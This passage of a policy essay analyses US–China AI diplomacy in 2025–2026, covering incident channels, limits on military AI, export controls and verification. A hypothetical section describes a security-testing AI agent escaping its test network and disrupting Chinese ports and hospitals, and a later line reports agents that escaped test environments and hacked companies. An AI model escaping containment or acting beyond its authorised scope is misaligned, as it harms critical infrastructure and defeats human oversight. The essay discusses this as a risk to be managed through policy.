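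By extension, Werner would ask both governments to build on the Lima statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Washington would have to negotiate before it had secured a lead, and Beijing would have to drop its resistance to crisis management. Both would gain, because a faulty targeting system could start a war that neither wanted.

Werner leaves open which systems a limit would cover, and his own defence policy makes the choice harder. He would reduce American forces stationed near China, disperse the rest, and help allies build up their coastal and air defences. This is meant to deny China control of the surrounding sea and air in a war, without seeking American dominance there. Large numbers of cheap autonomous drones would suit such a defence. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could therefore remove a tool that his less threatening strategy might need, and a narrower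 limit would require negotiators to distinguish defensive drones from offensive ones.

Others have been more definite. Simon told the Quincy Institute panel that military applications were "the big area" for an agreement. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended measures to prevent accidents, provided they did not put unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

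Werner again offers no means of verification. The nuclear weapons treaty he favours has the same gap, because no inspector can confirm that a government will refrain from striking first. He seems to value such promises mainly because they open negotiations. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but a general deciding whether to keep a human in the targeting process needs to know what the other side has built.

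### An illustration: an accident on the open internet

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent designed to find security flaws. The agent gets out of the test network and spreads to computers in Chinese ports and hospitals. Ships stop unloading. Chinese officers see an intrusion coming from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack.

With regular dialogue in place, American officials would call Chinese officials they already knew and tell them what had happened and which systems were at risk. The Chinese officials would take the call and report what they were seeing. Beijing's suspicion of American crisis management could still hinder this exchange, since an American official would be asking China to believe that an American cyberweapon had got loose by accident.

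Shared safety norms would specify in advance what the company had to report and how quickly. It might also have to stop similar tests, explain how to shut the agent down, and share the findings of an inquiry with both governments. Limits on military AI would require both armed forces to have a person, not an automated system, approve any retaliation. They would also have to keep the agent's targets separate from nuclear command.

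Such an event could also prompt the cooperation needed to deal with it. Simon reported hearing some Chinese people say that "we may need a small problem" to bring the two countries together. Counting on this is risky because, without prior contact, even a small accident could look like an attack.

The example also illustrates the main objection to joint safety work. To help Chinese hospitals remove the agent, the Americans might have to reveal the flaws it had exploited, and Chinese intelligence could then exploit them elsewhere.

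### Could safety work strengthen a rival?

Safety research and capability research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful military assistant. A good test of whether a model can help create a pathogen has to include some knowledge of how to create one. An American official could therefore accept everything Werner says about shared dangers and still refuse to share safety research.

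Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in their paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They argue that the risk depends on the kind of work, and assess how far cooperation on each kind would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

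A protocol for reporting accidents is a written procedure that a government can follow without learning how the other side trains its models. A verification tool is useful only if both sides trust it, so both have a reason to examine it together. Detailed tests for dangerous abilities are less suited to cooperation, because the questions and results could show a rival what to work on.

Cold War nuclear safety offers a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming them. American officials described the principle publicly, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer without making the warhead more powerful. The Americans could also explain the principle while keeping the design secret, since the details might have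 helped someone defeat the lock.

Some AI safety measures resemble these locks. A rule that two people must approve the release of a dangerous model is easy to describe and doesn't make any model more capable. But training a model to behave safely changes the model itself and may also improve its performance. The precedent therefore supports sharing procedures and general principles much more than it supports joint work on training.

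Werner's closest answer is that governments should reduce risks before they cut ties. He told the Quincy Institute panel that contact with China carries "real national security risks", but that Europe, Japan and South Korea were looking for ways to manage them. His examples are mostly about investment. A government that discovers a problem with an investment can close a factory or cancel a contract, but it can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it.

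Simon's idea of "smart openness" is better suited to AI. He sorts scientific cooperation into green, amber and red areas, so that governments can be open in some and guarded in others. Accident reporting would probably be green under the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues, and work on a model's dangerous abilities would probably be red. Simon also noted that the science agreement renewed in December 2024 was "more or less dormant", with no new money, so even its permitted areas gave the two governments little practice at this kind of cooperation.

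Werner's call for dialogue holds up best against the objection, because officials can discuss accidents and procedures without exchanging models or code. The shared norms he proposes also hold up where they consist of procedures, though joint testing would need tighter controls than he describes. Limits on military AI are the most vulnerable to the objection, since a government would have to reveal something about its weapons to prove it was complying. Joint research on verification might eventually reduce how much it had to reveal, which makes that research more important to Werner's agenda than he has indicated in his writing.

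## The proposals under Trump and Xi, 2025–2026

Official talks on AI lapsed after Geneva and resumed only in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials met in New York. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would warn each other of AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Werner had hoped since early 2025 that Trump might reach a settlement with China, but his comments on the diplomacy cover trade, Taiwan and the world economy and don't address AI.

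### Werner's hopes for a settlement

In *Could the US and China Conclude an Agreement Halting the Momentum* (Werner, 2025), published that April, Werner called Trump's interest in a deal an "unexpected bright spot". Trump had said the two countries together could solve all the world's problems, and Beijing was quietly exploring what it might offer. Werner thought Trump was better placed than Biden to conclude an agreement because Trump did not seek an advantage over China everywhere. Trump also saw the economy as a market, where the stronger bargainer squeezes the weaker, while Biden's officials saw it as a supply chain with key points they could control. Werner inferred from this that Trump would care less about "strangling China's access to technology".

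He was also alarmed. On 4 March Trump had raised tariffs on all Chinese goods by 10 per cent for the second time in two months, demanding that China immediately stop all production of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China's foreign ministry replied that it would "fight to the finish" in a tariff war or any other kind of war.

Werner considered Trump's hostility to the global order more dangerous than his erratic diplomacy. He thought the administration might expect Beijing to welcome an offer to wreck that order and let the great powers divide what was left. He argued that Beijing would refuse, because it relies on world trade rules, state sovereignty and working multilateral institutions. He admitted that nobody knew whether anyone in the administration had thought this far ahead.

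The warning applies more to his proposal for a global framework on AI, which would need functioning international institutions, than to a hotline, which two governments can run without them. He had called for the framework in Beijing ten days before the article appeared.

### Busan and Beijing

The tariff war nearly severed relations before Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Werner discussed that meeting on the Quincy Institute panel of May 2026 only in terms of trade and Taiwan. On a recent trip to Beijing and Shanghai, he had heard people regret that Xi had not pressed Trump on Taiwan at Busan, because a large American arms sale to the island followed. People there found Trump exhausting and didn't know what he wanted, but they were open to agreements.

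Werner thought the coming Beijing summit might at least approve regular contacts between officials, who could then prepare later meetings. He listed economic and political stability, pandemics and climate change as interests the two countries share. He did not include AI, although his colleague Denis Simon had just answered the moderator's questions about it.

Accounts differ on what Trump's visit to Beijing that May achieved on AI. In his essay for The Nation on 26 May, Werner called the outcomes "paltry", listing only some nice words and a Chinese promise to buy soybeans and aeroplanes. But Sheehan (2026) says in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries agreed after the summit to establish a governmental dialogue on AI. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, also dates the announcement of the dialogue to May.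 He adds that details were still scant as the September summit approached and that serious talks were not guaranteed.

These accounts are consistent if the May summit produced little more than a promise to talk. Werner's word "paltry" would then fairly describe the summit as a whole, but he left out the one result that bore directly on his call for cooperation on AI.

### "Unsound peace" and "unfettered confrontation"

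Werner conceded in the essay that the summit's vague commitment to "constructive strategic stability" might have been enough, given how close the two countries had come to an economic break the year before. His larger complaint was that the United States seemed stuck between two approaches that both increase the pressure toward conflict.

Werner calls the first "unsound peace". Trump had brought Elon Musk, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and a dozen other wealthy financiers and technology executives to Beijing, and said he would first ask Xi to "open up" China to them. Werner accepts that business ties between the two elites kept the peace for decades, but he blames those ties for the insecurity that turned Americans against China.

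Werner calls the foreign policy establishment's programme "unfettered confrontation". He says officials developed it in Trump's first term and Jake Sullivan systematised it under Biden, which helps explain why Werner gives so little credit to the AI diplomacy that Sullivan defends. As a recent example, Werner cites a resolution, cosponsored by 16 senators from both parties, that describes China as a threat to all of America's core interests.

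Werner instead proposes egalitarian reform at home and abroad, with higher labour standards, more public goods, decisive action on climate, and investment in places cut off from growth. He expects this to raise wages and demand, so that the world market grows and neither country needs to block the other's development. It would also remove the grievances that politicians direct at foreigners.

The essay contains no AI proposal, and its argument is hard to reconcile with Werner's view of chip controls. He and Huang both have reason to oppose the controls, in Huang's case because Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Yet if Washington relaxed them to please Nvidia, Werner would have to call the result an unsound peace, since it would enrich investors and leave workers no more secure. Timing is also a problem, because raising labour standards worldwide would take many years, and Kimmel was already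 reporting AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies.

### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

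Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Trade negotiators led the new dialogue, whereas a Chinese diplomat and American security officials had led the Geneva talks.

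Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts of the result, which use nearly the same words. Both said they would establish a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". Both seem to count New York as the first exchange, since they call this one the "next".

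The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government wrote "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments' texts differ less than their Woodside readouts did, since both now mention risk.

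Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The incident channel is close to what Werner's approach would recommend, though he did not propose it. Its weakness is practical. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two months later. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Werner's remedy is frequent contact, so that the official who answers already knows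 the caller. That would probably help with an accident, but officials might still leave the phone unanswered if their superiors ordered them to.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September he had also named runaway AI agents as a topic for the dialogue, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily, 2026).

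Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

On paper this goes further than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a conventional missile strike would also count as a major military action. But Bessent described the scope both as "any military decisions" and as major operations. A drone that picks a single target by itself would violate the first version but might be acceptable under the second. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring "human control", since an officer who starts a system and walks away has been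 involved but no longer controls it.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is also weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment in their readouts, whereas the Shenzhen understanding rests on an American official's television interview. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so the new understanding implies the Lima commitment. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or Lima in these remarks, and neither did the two governments in their September passages on AI, so the public record contains no explicit reaffirmation.

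It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but the Reuters report mentions no separate session of officials. As of early December 2026, the New York meeting is the only one both governments have confirmed. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, and Bessent said it had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips.

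Werner's prediction that Trump would care less than Biden about China's access to technology therefore looks partly right. Trump permits sales of a chip that Biden's rules kept from Chinese buyers, but his administration also closed a gap in the controls just before a summit. If Bessent's account is accurate, Xi still agreed to the military principle.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies would obey a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones did not. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a slowdown for everyone would help it catch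 up.

They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in it. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years. According to a closing note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the human authors. Much of the argument holds up on its merits.

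Werner's answer on motives is that China's foreign policy is "generally cautious, restrained, and system-supportive", though sometimes counterproductive. He would call the programme of denial a pure case of exclusion. Dodge and Hochberg themselves supply evidence that denial is incomplete. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

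Werner has no answer on verification. Even if Beijing's intentions are good now, they may change, and the American military can't base its plans on a historian's reading of Chinese motives. The best reply to his critics is that their own positions are in tension. They say computing power is hard to inspect, yet their policy requires governments to track chips closely enough to keep them out of China. Governments that could do that might also detect some very large training runs, though they still would not learn what the resulting models could do or how an army was using them.

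Most of the objection applies to treaties that set limits. The September agreement does not limit either country's models, so China would gain little by cheating, other than keeping an accident secret.

### Safety without trust

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a middle course that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The dialogue would help both do this better, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. Officials would warn each other about new threats and share approaches to testing models, for example for the ability to discover new pathogens or escape human control.

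Sheehan accepts that some of this could make a rival's models more capable, and proposes weighing that risk against the gain in safety. For example, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though he would not copy its censorship.

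His proposal avoids the commitment problem that Beckley raised with Werner in 2023, because neither side has to rely on a promise. The Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously. But over several meetings, the Americans can usually tell whether those officials have thought hard about it, which helps them predict what China will do. Without such information, each side will assume that the other is racing ahead with no precautions.

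Werner and Sheehan disagree most sharply about export controls. Sheehan says that if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips, the Americans should walk away, since a government that treats safety as a concession will implement it half-heartedly. Werner thinks the controls help cause the rivalry that makes AI dangerous, so he believes talks that permanently exclude them fail to address the main problem. Sheehan's point about motivation is convincing for laboratory safety, which takes sustained effort, but less so for a simple rule, such as a ban on autonomous nuclear launch, that a government could keep for purely selfish reasons.

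Kimmel also wants export controls kept in economic channels and out of the safety talks, but that separation is harder to maintain now that trade negotiators run both.

### What the veterans thought possible

Before the September summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six participants in track two talks on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for their value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

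Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about achieving it. They thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track two participants were more hopeful on nearly every issue.

Kimmel ranked four areas highest for combined feasibility and value: the risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. He recommends starting with the first three in a working group, because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

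The sample was only thirteen people, drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, and the former officials' ratings are American guesses about what Beijing would do. Still, the gap between the groups should worry Werner, because the people with the most experience of the government-to-government dialogue he recommends expected the least from it.

Werner could reply that they became pessimistic under administrations that practised exclusion, but some of them had served under Obama, when by his own account diplomatic contacts were robust. Kimmel cites Xi's 2015 agreement with Obama to stop the theft of trade secrets by hacking, which depended on each side's "intent" and proved short-lived and unenforceable.

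### How willing is Beijing?

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote shared governance. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, designed to let Beijing set the rules. Under Werner's framework, Washington would look for useful parts to support. Li's proposal doesn't show which view is right, because a government might found such a body either to make AI safer or to gain influence. It also doesn't commit China to any concession in talks with the United States.

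Four months later Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only about four intrusions succeeded. Spying and safety talks can coexist, as they did in the Cold War, but the episode gives American officials a reason to be careful about what they share.

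Kimmel reports that Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In 2023, Werner had also called the chip controls a "blockade", and the accusation supports his view that Beijing does not separate AI safety from those controls. Kimmel also warns that the two sides can use the same words while pursuing different aims. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

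Denis Simon's impressions are more encouraging. He joined the Quincy Institute panel from Beijing after, by his count, at least four major AI workshops and conferences in two or three months. He found strong Chinese interest in some mechanism for the two countries to manage the technology together.

That makes it more plausible that Chinese specialists want talks for their own sake. But people at conferences do not negotiate for the government, and favouring a mechanism is easier than telling American officials about an accident in a Chinese laboratory.
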